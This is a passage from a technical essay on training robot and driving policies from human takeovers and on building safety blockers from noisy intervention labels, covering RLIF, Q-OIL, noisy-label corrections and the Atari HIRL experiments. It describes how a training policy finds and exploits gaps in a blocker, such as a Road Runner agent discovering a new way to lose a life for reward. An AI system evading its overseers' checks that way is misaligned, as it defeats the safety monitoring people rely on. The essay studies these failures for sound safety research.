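$V^*$ is the value of the best policy, $V^{\text{exp}}$ that of the overseer's own driving, and $V^{\text{ref}}$ that of the policy behind the overseer's judgement. The number $\epsilon$ measures how often the trained policy would choose differently from the overseer. The first term means that an overseer who judges better than they drive can still produce a good policy. The corresponding bound for DAgger reflects only the overseer's driving, not their judgement. The second term grows with the overseer's leniency. At a discount factor of 0.99, it equals $100\,\delta\epsilon$, so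 a tolerant overseer can make the guarantee almost useless. The proof also assumes that the overseer reacts to the current action without delay.

### How well the penalty works

The simulated tests used a robot hand turning a pen and two simplified bodies that walk or hop. The pen scores are success rates in per cent. For the other scores, 100 matches a reference expert.

| Task | Overseer's own score | RLIF | RLIF, takeovers at random times | HG-DAgger |
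|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | About 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| Pen | About 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walking | About 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 |
| Walking | About 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Hopping | About 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

RLIF trained a policy that walked as well as the expert even when the overseer could barely walk. This depended on the timing of the takeovers, and the score fell from 103 to 19 when they came at random. Random timing hardly mattered when the overseer was a strong walker. HG-DAgger also reached 113 with a strong overseer who took over at random and was in control about 85% of the time, so a skilled overseer who is in control most of the time can make up for uninformative labels.

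Poor judgement about takeovers is harder to overcome. When the weak walker used an equally weak value estimate to decide when to take over, RLIF's score fell from 103 to 34. RLIF therefore still needs an expert at spotting mistakes.

*RLIF* also includes tests with a human operator and a real robot arm. The arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres, succeeding in all 20 trials after six rounds of practice, or about 20 minutes. It learned to unfold a cloth with 95% success after seven rounds. The operator took over whenever the arm appeared to be doing badly, which is a less precise rule than the formula, so the idea does not depend on a simulated overseer.

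When Teegavarapu and colleagues had four people supervise RLIF on two simulated arm tasks, it failed to learn within the 8,000 to 12,000 steps allowed. They had found that people tend to step in when progress stalls, so the last action before a takeover is often no worse than the others. That could explain the failure, but so could the small number of steps or the lack of a task reward, which some competing methods had. Since they were also testing their own method, the result is better evidence that RLIF's performance depends on the setting than that it doesn't work with people.

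### How a late penalty travels backwards

RLIF penalises only one action per takeover, and that action is rarely the one that caused the trouble. As in RIFT, value learning can pass the penalty back. The critic, the network that estimates the value of each action, repeatedly moves its estimate towards

$$r_t+\gamma\,Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}),$$

so each action takes on a share of the value of the next one. If nothing else changes the outcome, an action $k$ steps before the penalised one ends up with a value of $-\gamma^k$.

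| Steps before the penalised action | Time at ten steps a second | Weight at $\gamma=0.99$ | Weight at $\gamma=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 s | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 1.2 s | 0.89 | 0.28 |
| 20 | 2 s | 0.82 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 5 s | 0.61 | 0.005 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, the value used in RLIF's experiments, most of the penalty reaches an action 12 steps earlier, roughly when the drift towards the van began. With 0.9, only about a quarter of the penalty reaches that action, and errors in the critic's estimates could easily hide it.

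A high discount factor also penalises harmless actions. Five seconds before the penalised action, the car was keeping to its lane, yet that step gets a value of −0.61. This often does no harm because the policy compares actions in the same state. If the car would have drifted later whatever it did, every action in that state gets the same −0.61 and the policy's choice doesn't change. Other runs that pass through the same state without a takeover also raise its value towards zero.

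The penalty misleads the policy when a harmless action is always followed by a mistake. Suppose the car drifts after every lane change because it straightens up too late. The critic then gives the lane change a low value, and the policy may stop changing lanes before it has learned to straighten up. It then collects no data that could correct the estimate. A low discount factor would reduce the penalty on the lane change, but also on the early part of any slow drift.

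The simulated moon landing described earlier gives some idea of how much delay this approach can tolerate. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* compares RIFT with a stand-in for RLIF, which is RIFT without the penalty for departing from the starting policy. The stand-in succeeded 62% of the time with no delay, between 27% and 46% with delays of 4 to 20 steps, and about 1% with a delay of 32 steps. RIFT succeeded about 99% of the time at every delay up to 64 steps.

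Discounting cannot explain the collapse at 32 steps, because $0.99^{32}$ is still 0.72. A more likely cause is that many different actions can come between the mistake and the stop, so the critic cannot identify which one caused the stop. RIFT can fall back on what its starting policy already did well. The test was easier than real driving in two respects. Every delay within an experiment was the same length, whereas people's delays vary. If the run ended before the overseer reacted, the stop counted at the final step, so even a crash the overseer was too slow to prevent led to a penalty.

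### Rewarding the overseer's steps

Other methods reward what the overseer does after taking over. This helps a robot that gets a reward only when it completes the task, because trial and error may take a long time to produce a first success. A small bonus $b$ on every human-controlled step draws the policy towards the places the human took the robot.

With a single critic, the bonus also raises the estimated value of the actions that provoked the takeover. Suppose $b$ is 0.025, the value Teegavarapu and colleagues list for Q-OIL, and the policy has learned to repeat a correction that lasts 20 steps. At a discount factor of 0.99, the bonuses are worth about 0.46 at the first corrected step. They add about 0.45 to the critic's value for the mistake just before it, nearly half the reward for completing the task, so the policy learns that making the mistake leads to more reward. In a toy test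 on a 20-by-20 grid, a single critic overvalued the squares that the program had visited, and the policy got stuck before reaching the goal.

Q-OIL prevents this with two critics. The task critic $Q_{\text{TD}}$ learns only from the task reward, and the optimistic critic $Q_{\text{Opt}}$ adds the bonus. They move their estimates towards

$$\begin{aligned}
Q_{\text{TD}}(s,a)&\leftarrow r^{\text{task}}+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,[Q_{\text{TD}}(s',a')],\\
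Q_{\text{Opt}}(s,a)&\leftarrow r^{\text{task}}+b\cdot\mathbb{1}[\text{human in control}]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,[Q_{\text{TD}}(s',a')].
\end{aligned}$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the policy's next action. Both rules estimate future reward with the task critic, which contains no bonus, so each human-controlled step gets only its own bonus of 0.025 and the mistake before the takeover gets none. The policy chooses actions that the optimistic critic rates highly, with a small added incentive to imitate the human's actions. As takeovers become rarer, fewer steps in the data have a bonus, and the policy's training goes back to following the task reward.

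Q-OIL does not require the time when the hazard began, because the steps before a takeover keep their ordinary task reward. But neural networks spread values between similar situations, so some of the bonus can still spread from one to another. In simulation, success with two critics stayed stable as the researchers raised the bonus from 0.01 to 0.5, but success with one critic fell as the bonus grew.

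On a real robot arm with one supervisor, Q-OIL's success rate was 10% to 50% higher than other methods' across three tasks, with almost 30% less human control. The most informative comparison is with BC+RL, which is the same method with the bonus set to zero. Both methods fine-tuned a pretrained robot model on a pair of arms. Q-OIL put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in half of 30 attempts, and BC+RL never did. The human controlled 18% of the training steps for Q-OIL in that task and 25% for BC+RL. In a pouring task, Q-OIL succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts and BC+RL in 3, but that is too few attempts to be sure of a difference.

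### What each method needs from the overseer

Two other methods fall between copying corrections and rewarding them. HIL-SERL, by Luo and others, stores the human's steps alongside the robot's as data for reinforcement learning. Teegavarapu and colleagues say it makes minimal assumptions about how people intervene. A bad correction does limited harm because the critic scores each step by what it leads to. Proxy Value Propagation, by Peng and others, trains the critic to score human actions higher than the robot's. This helps only if the human actions are better, and in the robot-arm study they often were not.

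| Method | Use of the overseer's steps | What has to be reliable |
|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Copies them | The overseer's driving |
| EIL | Copies them and marks the steps before as bad | The driving and the timing |
| RLIF | Stores them, and penalises the last step before | The timing |
| HIL-SERL | Stores them as data for reinforcement learning | The task reward |
| Proxy Value Propagation | Values them above the robot's own actions | The overseer's choice of actions |
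| Q-OIL | Adds a bonus and copies them lightly | The task reward, and the general direction of the corrections |

The more a method relies on the human's actions, the faster it can learn from a good overseer. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that HG-DAgger was competitive with perfect simulated overseers, and that most methods reached high success rates with them. Q-OIL's lead grew as the corrections got worse. HIL-SERL, which relies least on the human's actions, needed substantially more human effort than Q-OIL when real people supervised it, and it did not learn the simulated tasks in the time allowed.

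Rankings like these depend on how the simulated overseer decides to step in. HIL-SERL did better when takeovers came at random than when they followed bad actions, while takeovers that followed bad actions favoured HG-DAgger. RLIF also got its best results with simulated overseers that followed RLIF's own model of takeovers. A method can therefore seem robust to label errors because its test contained only the kinds of error it handles well.

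### Whether reinforcement learning makes clean labels unnecessary

*RLIF* makes a strong case that corrections need not be good, and Q-OIL's results support it. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* argues that methods such as RLIF still assume, without stating it, that takeovers carry enough information to determine the whole task. This is slightly unfair, since *RLIF* does say that takeovers must track how badly the policy is doing. But an overseer can meet that condition in the few states they care about and leave the rest of the task unspecified, as happened with the moon lander that avoided the ground.

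RIFT's noise tests seem to offer the best support for doing without clean labels. In one test, the simulated overseer failed to press the stop button on 95% of the steps where it should have, and RIFT still landed the craft 97% of the time. In another, false stops would have interrupted 80% of successful flights, and RIFT landed 92% of the time. The landing rate fell to 61% only when false stops would have interrupted 99% of successful flights.

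These were random errors, which policies tolerate most easily. If a danger lasts 12 steps and the overseer misses each step independently with a probability of 95%, they still catch it in at least one step 46% of the time. Over many runs, missing a share $p$ of dangerous steps only shrinks the average penalty from 1 to $1-p$, and the policy can still learn from the remaining penalty. For an overseer who never notices pedestrians away from crosswalks, $p$ is 1 for that hazard, so the penalty is zero and more training will not restore it. If the task also rewards arriving quickly, the policy may even learn to drive past such pedestrians at speed.

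Most of this evidence concerns task success. The main results of RLIF and Q-OIL come from tasks with pegs, pens, cloths and walking bodies, and they measure completed tasks or distance covered, not dangerous moments. Teegavarapu and colleagues kept their real robot arm safe by limiting its movements to a fixed box, which worked regardless of the quality of the takeover labels. *RLIF* leaves the safety of letting a policy explore under supervision to future work. Unlike a robot arm, a car in traffic cannot be allowed to fail many times while the critic learns which action caused the failure.

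There is less evidence on safety, and most of it comes from driving. With the model car, HG-DAgger avoided collisions at least as well as EIL, although HG-DAgger ignores the labels on the steps before a takeover. In LfDI's simulated driving tests, by contrast, inferring when the driving went wrong reduced the share of runs that ended early, most clearly on the highway. Neither experiment tested whether a reinforcement learner such as RLIF or Q-OIL would drive safely with poor labels.

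The moon landing task comes closest to such a test, because a crash counts as a failure. In one version, the overseer decided when to stop the craft based on its horizontal motion or position and ignored how fast it was descending. RIFT learned to avoid these stops and usually landed. When it failed, it crashed into the ground, a danger the overseer's rule did not cover.

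## How label errors change what a blocker lets through

The same number of wrong labels can do little harm to a blocker or cause it to miss a whole class of danger, depending on the pattern of the errors.

### When the errors are random

Let $p$ be the true probability that a given action is dangerous. It can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, because the camera image may not determine what happens next, such as whether a child on the kerb steps into the road.

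The earlier formula for an overseer's intervention rate also gives the recorded probability of "unsafe" for a single action. It adds the chance of a caught danger to the chance of a false alarm:

$$q=(1-m)p+f(1-p)=f+(1-f-m)p.$$

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) prove in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* that the formula also holds when $m$ and $f$ vary with the situation. If $m$ and $f$ are constant, $q$ rises in a straight line from $f$ for a certainly safe action to $1-m$ for a certainly dangerous one.

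Suppose an overseer judges 1,000,000 decisions, of which 1,000 are dangerous. The overseer misses 20% of the dangerous decisions and raises a false alarm on 0.5% of the safe ones.

| | Label "unsafe" | Label "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 800 | 200 |
| Safe | 4,995 | 994,005 |

Only 800 of the 5,795 "unsafe" labels (13.8%) are correct, although the overseer judged more than 99% of the decisions correctly. Unsafe decisions are so rare that even a small false-alarm rate produces far more wrong "unsafe" labels than correct ones.

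With enough data, the classifier's output approaches $q=0.005+0.795p$. A threshold of 0.5 on this output blocks an action only when $p$ exceeds 0.62, so an action with an even chance of being dangerous goes through. But $q$ always rises with $p$, so the classifier still ranks the actions correctly, and the engineer can fix the problem by lowering the threshold. A threshold of about 0.085 would block every action with more than a 10% chance of being dangerous.

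The threshold can only be lowered so far. The classifier outputs 0.5% even for a perfectly safe action, so any threshold below that blocks everything. It outputs 1.3% for an action with a 1% chance of danger, and telling the two apart takes many similar examples.

### When the misses are all of one kind

Now suppose that the 200 missed dangers are all pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The table above stays the same, and so does the average miss rate. But the miss rate is now 100% for these pedestrians and zero for every other danger. With $m=1$, the formula becomes

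$$q=f(1-p),$$

which falls as the danger rises. A harmless encounter with such a pedestrian has an output of 0.5%, like any other safe driving, and a certain collision has an output of zero. No threshold can stop the collision without also stopping everything else.

Menon and colleagues rule this case out by assuming that $m+f$ is below 1 in every situation. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) makes the same assumption and stresses that the label must be informative in each situation, not just on average. In the example, $m+f$ averages 0.205, so an engineer who checked only the average would miss the problem.

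The classifier can also rank a harmless wait above a collision when the overseer takes over for some of the pedestrians. Suppose the overseer takes over for 10% of them, and impatiently takes over during 30% of harmless waits at junctions. The classifier then outputs about 0.1 for a near-certain collision and 0.3 for a harmless wait. A threshold low enough to stop the collision also stops the car from waiting.

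Some situation-dependent errors do leave the ranking intact. Menon and colleagues prove that this happens when the errors cluster around close calls. Both error rates must depend only on how dangerous the action is, peaking where $p$ is near 0.5 and falling towards either end, and $m-f$ must not grow as the danger increases. In one of their tests, they flipped 30% of the labels on handwritten sixes and sevens, mostly on digits that were hard to tell apart. A simple classifier trained on these labels still got 94% of the digits right. These label errors resemble those of an overseer who wavers only over close calls, rather than those of one who misses an obvious cyclist because of low sun.

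Another of their results is less useful to a blocker than it first appears. If $m$ and $f$ are equal in each situation and below 0.5, then $q$ exceeds 0.5 exactly when $p$ does, even if the shared error rate differs between situations. A classifier that decides at 0.5 needs no correction. But to act at some other true probability $t$, the threshold on the output has to be

$$t+f(1-2t),$$

which depends on the situation. To block at a 10% chance of danger, the engineer needs a threshold of 0.116 where the error rate is 2% and 0.34 where it is 30%. Blockers need low thresholds, so they fall outside the guarantee.

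### Which of the overseer's errors are random

Each source of error described in the earlier sections can produce both kinds of noise.

| Source | Close to random | Situation-dependent |
|---|---|---|
| Late takeovers | Reaction time varies for reasons unrelated to the road | The first steps of a slow drift always carry a "safe" label |
| Shifting standards | One overseer wavers over close calls | A lenient overseer works the night shifts |
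| Lapses of attention | The overseer glances away at arbitrary moments | The overseer has stopped expecting a rare hazard |
| Other motives | Curiosity about the controls | Impatience at junctions, or a rule about the depot gate |

Most of the errors that matter seem to belong in the last column. In the drifting-car example, the danger lasts 12 steps before the takeover, and the label window covers only the last eight. If every takeover is that late, the miss rate is 100% for the first four steps of a drift and zero for the rest, the same pattern as with the pedestrians. If delays vary, a few takeovers come early enough for the window to reach the start of the drift, and a low threshold can then catch some of the danger there. Varying delays make it harder to choose a window, but they are better in this respect than a constant long delay.

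Lapses also depend on the policy, since overseers tend to miss a larger share of hazards as it improves.

### Why test scores hide the missed dangers

Engineers test a blocker on held-back labels, which come from the same overseer as its training labels and contain the same errors. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025) warn in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* that an assessment based on biased test labels may inherit the bias.

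The table shows how three blockers would score if the million decisions were the test set.

| Blocker | Agreement with the overseer's labels | Dangers stopped | Safe actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates the overseer perfectly | 100% | 800 of 1,000 | 4,995 |
| Stops exactly the dangerous actions | 99.48% | 1,000 of 1,000 | 0 |
| Never stops anything | 99.42% | 0 of 1,000 | 0 |

The perfect imitator gets the best possible score but lets 200 dangers through. The ideal blocker scores only 0.06 percentage points higher than a blocker that does nothing. Counting only the "unsafe" labels makes it look even worse, because it reproduces 13.8% of them.

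A classifier can imitate an overseer perfectly only if the overseer's errors follow a pattern in the inputs. Suppose instead that the errors are random, so nothing in the image predicts them, and that the image shows clearly whether an action is dangerous. The classifier then outputs 0.8 for every danger and 0.005 for every safe action, so blocking at 0.5 stops all 1,000 dangers and no safe actions. This blocker is better than the overseer who trained it, but its test score is 99.48%, lower than the imitator's. A rise in the test score may therefore mean that the classifier has learned more of the overseer's mistakes.

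A fair test needs labels from another source, such as reviewers who step through the recordings. Choosing steps at random is inefficient, because only 200 of the 994,205 steps labeled "safe" are missed dangers. Reviewers who checked 10,000 of those steps at random would find about two. If they found none, the log could still plausibly contain up to about 300 missed dangers.

### How a learning policy finds the gaps

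Even a test with perfect labels measures the blocker on actions that an earlier policy proposed. If the policy keeps training behind the blocker, it proposes more of the high-reward actions that the blocker lets through, including dangerous ones.

Suppose driving fast past pedestrians saves time. In the original million decisions, the policy proposed 200 of these dangerous passes and 800 dangerous actions of other kinds. The blocker stops the 800, so the policy learns to avoid them and proposes only 50 per million. It also learns that the fast passes save time, and proposes them 100 times as often.

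| | Other dangers proposed | Fast passes proposed | Share of dangers stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| After more training | 50 | 20,000 | 0.25% |

In this invented example, the share can fall sharply even though the blocker itself has not changed. This may be part of why the blocker built by Saunders and colleagues failed in the Atari game Road Runner.

Training a policy with a blocker in place can also turn the blocker's random errors into systematic ones. A network trained on a limited log gives some dangerous actions low risk scores by chance. A fixed policy rarely proposes those actions, but a policy that tries thousands of variations and repeats whatever earns the most reward is likely to find some of them and keep using them.

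New labels from the changed policy would close these gaps, except where the overseer habitually misses the danger.

### How false alarms raise the threshold

At ten decisions a second, a million decisions take about 28 hours. A blocker that copied all 4,995 false alarms would stop a safe action 180 times an hour. If the false alarms came in runs of eight steps, the car would still brake for no reason about 22 times an hour.

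Users would probably demand a higher threshold to reduce needless stops. Uber made its car delay emergency braking by a second for a similar reason. Raising the threshold removes the stops with the lowest scores first, and these are not necessarily the least dangerous. Suppose harmless waits at junctions score 0.3, and pedestrians at dusk score 0.25 because the overseer catches them only a quarter of the time. Raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.35 ends the needless stops at junctions, but the car also no longer stops for the pedestrians. Passengers notice the smoother ride the same day, but they may not notice the missed pedestrians until there is a crash.

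Checking the "unsafe" labels by hand is a safer remedy. There are only 5,795 of them, compared with nearly a million "safe" ones, and removing the false alarms lets the engineer keep the threshold low.

### Correcting the loss

Three general repairs for wrong labels come from research on classification. The first changes the *loss*, the penalty that a classifier tries to minimise in training. Let $\ell_1$ be the loss on a step if its label is "unsafe" and $\ell_0$ the loss if its label is "safe". Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, replace them with

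$$\tilde{\ell}_1=\frac{(1-f)\,\ell_1-m\,\ell_0}{1-f-m},\qquad
\tilde{\ell}_0=\frac{(1-m)\,\ell_0-f\,\ell_1}{1-f-m}.$$

For a dangerous step, the label is "unsafe" with probability $1-m$ and "safe" with probability $m$. The average corrected loss is $(1-m)\tilde{\ell}_1+m\tilde{\ell}_0$, which equals $\ell_1$, the loss from the correct label. The same calculation for a safe step gives $\ell_0$.

With the overseer's rates of 20% and 0.5%, the corrected losses are

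$$\tilde{\ell}_1=1.252\,\ell_1-0.252\,\ell_0,\qquad \tilde{\ell}_0=1.006\,\ell_0-0.006\,\ell_1.$$

Each "unsafe" label counts as 1.252 dangers, and each "safe" label subtracts a small fraction of a danger. Over the whole log, the total is 1,000 dangers, which is the true number.

The correction needs $m$ and $f$, and when danger is rare it is very sensitive to $f$. If $f is really 0.5% but the engineer believes it is 0.4%, the corrected labels add up to about 2,255 dangers. If the engineer believes it is 0.58%, they add up to slightly less than zero. An error in the miss rate $m$ matters much less. Using 10% when it is really 20% gives 888 dangers.

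*Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016), which extends the correction to more than two classes, acknowledges that the negative terms can also push the corrected loss below zero. With a common loss such as log loss, a large network can lower the corrected loss without limit by memorising the "unsafe" steps. The paper suggests a milder correction that assumes somewhat fewer errors.

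Natarajan and colleagues also give a simpler version, which only changes how much each class counts. "Unsafe" steps get the weight $1-\alpha$ and "safe" steps get the weight $\alpha$, with

$$\alpha=\frac{1-m+f}{2}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is 0.4025, which is also the output that corresponds to a true probability of 0.5. With enough data and a flexible classifier, reweighting therefore has the same effect as lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4025.

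Both versions assume that the error rates depend only on whether the step was dangerous. Both help very little with the 200 pedestrian steps, because those steps are all labeled "safe" and the corrected loss treats them like the rest of the safe driving. Giving them their own miss rate of 100% doesn't help either, since their labels then contain no information about danger for the formula to recover.

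### Finding suspect labels

Another approach is to look for labels that a trained classifier disagrees with. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, do this in four steps, given here for two classes:

1. Split the data into parts and score each part with a classifier trained on the others, so that no classifier scores a label it has already seen.
2. Average the "unsafe" scores of all steps labelled "unsafe". This is the threshold $t_1$. Average the "safe" scores of all steps labelled "safe" to get $t_0$.
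3. Flag a "safe" step if its "unsafe" score is at least $t_1$, and an "unsafe" step if its "safe" score is at least $t_0$. If a step passes both thresholds, the higher score decides.
4. Remove the flagged steps and train again, giving each class more weight to make up for the steps it lost.

If the overseer's errors are random and danger is clear from the image, the method works perfectly on the million decisions. Dangerous steps have an "unsafe" score of 0.8, and safe steps have one of 0.005. Most steps labeled "unsafe" are false alarms, so $t_1$ is only 0.115. All 200 missed dangers score above it, so the method flags them. It also flags the false alarms, because their "safe" score of 0.995 is just above the other threshold, $t_0$, which is 0.9948. That margin is so thin that small errors in the scores would spoil the result.

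The method finds none of the 200 label errors involving pedestrians. The classifier has learned that the overseer lets these situations pass, so its predictions match the wrong labels. Northcutt and colleagues assume that errors depend only on the true class. The method might still flag a few of these pedestrians if the classifier scores them like pedestrians at crosswalks.

Pickler and colleagues measured how much harder real errors are to find. They ranked labels from most to least suspect and assumed that a specialist corrected the top N, where N was the number of errors in the data. A perfect ranking would leave no errors. The best all-round method averaged the classifier's predictions over every pass through the training data, then compared the average for the recorded class with the highest average among the other classes. The last column is for the rule in step 3.

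| Photos | Errors | Labels wrong at first | Errors left, best all-round method | Errors left, Confident Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photos of ten kinds of object) | Random | 20% | 7% | 24% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random | 50% | 6% | 12% |
| CIFAR-10 | Real | 40% | 13% | 28% |
| Clothing | Real | 38% | 28% | 42% |
| Food | Real | 19% | 35% | 66% |

The second and third rows give the fairest comparison because they cover the same photos at similar error rates. Real errors were about twice as likely to escape. The clothing and food photos differ in too many other ways to attribute their results to the kind of error alone.

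An overall figure like this could be misleading for a blocker because it combines two kinds of error that need separate counts. The million decisions contain 5,195 wrong labels, of which 4,995 are false alarms and 200 are missed dangers. A method that found every false alarm and no missed dangers would leave only 4% of the errors, better than any result in the table, but the blocker would still let all 200 pedestrians be hit.

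Many methods discard suspect labels automatically during training. Co-Teaching trains two networks, and each selects the examples it fits best to train the other. DivideMix also uses how well the networks fit each example, but it keeps the suspect examples and drops only their labels. Both methods rely on networks fitting correct labels more easily than wrong ones.

Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, tested what happens when that assumption fails. They degraded CIFAR-10 photos with effects such as snow or graininess, had four classifiers label the results, and picked one of the four labels at random for each photo. They then trained new networks on the original photos with these labels. For comparison, they used an existing dataset in which weak classifiers had labelled undamaged photos.

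| Source of the wrong labels | Labels wrong | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, Co-Teaching | Accuracy, DivideMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photos with added snow | 19% | 78.9% | 84.3% | 67.6% |
| Weak classifiers | 48% | 63.3% | 65.8% | 57.8% |
| Grainy photos | 49% | 60.6% | 44.9% | 45.8% |

Co-Teaching helped in the first two cases and did serious harm in the third, although the last two had almost the same share of wrong labels. The classifiers had labelled many different grainy objects as frogs, and only 24% of the photos labelled "frog" showed one. Islam and colleagues argue that such concentrated errors can be as easy to learn as the correct labels, so Co-Teaching keeps them and throws out correct ones. DivideMix did worse than ordinary training in all three cases, so its result is harder to interpret.

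These experiments used programs as labellers, and a far larger share of the labels were wrong than in a typical takeover log. But what a blocker lets through depends on the error rate within each kind of situation, not the rate across the whole log. In the pedestrian example, only 0.5% of all labels are wrong, but they include every label on a dangerous encounter with these pedestrians.

### Treating silence as unknown

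The third repair, *positive-unlabelled learning*, treats "unsafe" labels as correct and every other step as unlabelled. It suits takeover logs in one respect, because the lack of a takeover is only weak evidence that a step was safe. *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025), which uses the technique in reinforcement learning, points out that treating all unlabelled examples as negative wrongly penalises the positives among them.

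Let $\pi$ be the true share of dangerous steps. A common version of the method minimises

$$\pi\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{unsafe}}[\ell_1]+\max\!\big(0,\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{all}}[\ell_0]-\pi\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{unsafe}}[\ell_0]\big),$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{\text{unsafe}}$ is the average over steps labelled "unsafe" and $\mathbb{E}_{\text{all}}$ is the average over every step. The first term trains the classifier to recognise the known dangers. The second treats the whole log as safe and then subtracts the share that was really dangerous. The maximum stops this term from going below zero, which avoids the runaway losses of the earlier correction.

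Suppose a reviewer has removed the 4,995 false alarms, leaving 800 correct "unsafe" labels, and $\pi$ is known to be 0.001. The average over the whole log includes all 1,000 dangers as if they were safe. Subtracting 0.001 times the average over the 800 known dangers removes their contribution, as long as the 200 missed dangers resemble the 800 known ones.

This resemblance is the method's main condition. *In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) calls it "selected completely at random" and describes it as a standard assumption in the field. For an overseer, it means that every danger is equally likely to prompt a takeover. The method also needs $\pi$, which replaces the noise rate, as *Unbiased Loss Functions for Multilabel Classification with Missing Labels* (2021) notes. An engineer cannot calculate $\pi$ from the log without knowing how many dangers the overseer missed.

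A review has to remove the false alarms first because the method treats every "unsafe" label as correct. Without that review, 86% of the driving labeled unsafe would be safe.

If the missed dangers are all pedestrians, they don't resemble the known ones. The subtraction then removes too much of the familiar dangers and still counts the pedestrians as safe. Newer methods relax the condition that missed and known dangers be alike by letting the chance of a label vary. *PUe* (2026) uses *propensity weighting*, which weights each labelled danger by one divided by its chance of being caught, so a danger that overseers catch a quarter of the time counts four times. This requires an estimate of that chance, and it can't correct for a danger that nobody ever catches, because there are no labelled examples to weight.

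*AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) tests its method on data where clearer positives were more likely to be labeled, much as obvious dangers are more likely to prompt a takeover. The method performed well, but the test differs from the pedestrian case, because the pedestrians have no chance of being labeled. The formula that chose the labels in the test made the clearest positives at most about seven times as likely to be labeled as the least clear, so every kind of positive had some chance.

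Dangers like these need new labels, and reviewers can find them much faster by searching one kind of situation at a time. Suppose pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks appear in 2,000 steps of the log, including the 200 dangerous ones. Checking 100 of those 2,000 steps would find about ten missed dangers, compared with about two from checking 10,000 steps chosen at random from the whole log. The engineer first has to think of searching for these crossings, or have a detector that finds pedestrians whether or not anyone took over.

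## Experiments with blockers trained on human interventions

Few researchers have trained a blocker on human interventions and then counted what it let through. The earliest experiments used games, where a program can check whether a catastrophe happened without relying on the overseer's judgment.

### Three Atari games

In 2017, Saunders and colleagues tested HIRL, their method for replacing a human overseer with a classifier, on three Atari games. They chose one catastrophe for each:

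- **Pong:** the paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen (which is harmless in the normal game).
- **Space Invaders:** the player shoots its own defensive barriers.
- **Road Runner:** the player loses a life on the first level, usually by touching the Coyote that chases it.

After two authors had overseen each slowed-down game for about 4.5 hours, the blocker took over and the game ran at its usual speed for 12 to 24 hours. Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Agents with the blocker caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well.

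The Pong blocker also worked on agents it had not been trained on, stopping every attempt to enter the forbidden zone. These included agents with different networks, one with a different learning algorithm, and one that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the zone. The last agent was a demanding test because it already tried to enter the zone. But danger in Pong depends mostly on the position of the paddle, so the classifier had an easy rule to learn.

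Saunders and colleagues also tried penalising catastrophes without blocking them, but those agents never entirely stopped causing them. Even the Pong agent trained with a blocker kept attempting a catastrophe about once every 100,000 frames after mastering the game. The attempts stopped only when the researchers froze its network and removed the randomness from its choices, which suggests that continued training made it forget the penalty. The blocker therefore has to stay in place while the policy learns, and any type of catastrophe it fails to block can still happen throughout that time.

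### The failure in Road Runner

In Road Runner, an agent can score more by losing a life at the right moment, because it then repeats part of the first level, where it scores more than on the harder second level. An early blocker stopped the usual form of this trick, and deaths were rare for a long time, apart from a few spikes. After 16 million frames, the agent found another form. It moved along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote to kill it. The death rate rose almost to the level without oversight. Saunders and colleagues think the blocker failed because this position looked different from the others.

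They then looked for mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames, spent 20 minutes correcting them, and retrained the blocker.

| Oversight in Road Runner | Deaths per frame | Deaths per million frames |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.005 | 5,000 |
| Early blocker | 0.002 | 2,000 |
| Blocker retrained on corrected labels | 0.0001 | 100 |

To find the mistakes, they reviewed recorded episodes and searched for frames where the blocker's output differed from the label. They list this cleaning for Space Invaders and Road Runner but not for Pong. Twenty minutes for 20,000 frames is 0.06 seconds per frame, so they cannot have judged each frame again as carefully as in the original labelling.

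Like Confident Learning, a search for disagreements is unlikely to find a kind of danger that the overseers always missed. Reviewing whole episodes can catch some of these errors in Road Runner, where a missed danger usually ends in a visible death, but a car's log has no such marker for a near miss.

The twentyfold drop in deaths suggests that label errors can matter even when careful people label a slowed game. But the before-and-after comparison had no control. Saunders and colleagues did not report retraining a blocker on the uncorrected labels, which would have shown how much retraining achieves by itself. A retrained network has different weak spots, so the old trick might have failed against it even without the label corrections. The early blocker's average also includes the period after the agent found the trick, so part of the improvement may have occurred only because the next agent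 did not find a new one.

They also do not say how many labels they changed, or whether the errors were missed dangers or false alarms, so it is unclear whether the corrections involved the top right-hand corner. If the agent never went there while people were watching, the log contained no frames from that corner to correct.

The 100 deaths per million frames that remained may not all come from the classifier's mistakes either. When the blocker stopped an action in Road Runner, the agent had to choose again. The blocker always allowed the action with the lowest danger score so that the agent could move, which meant it let one through even if every available action was deadly.

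Slowing the game removed most of the reaction delay, and the overseers probably applied similar standards because they had helped define the catastrophes. The experiment is therefore better evidence about occasional slips than about the late takeovers and shifting standards of ordinary overseers.

### The price of a label

Saunders and colleagues estimated the time a person must spend watching as

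$$C=t_{\text{human}}\times\rho\times N_{\text{cat}}.$$

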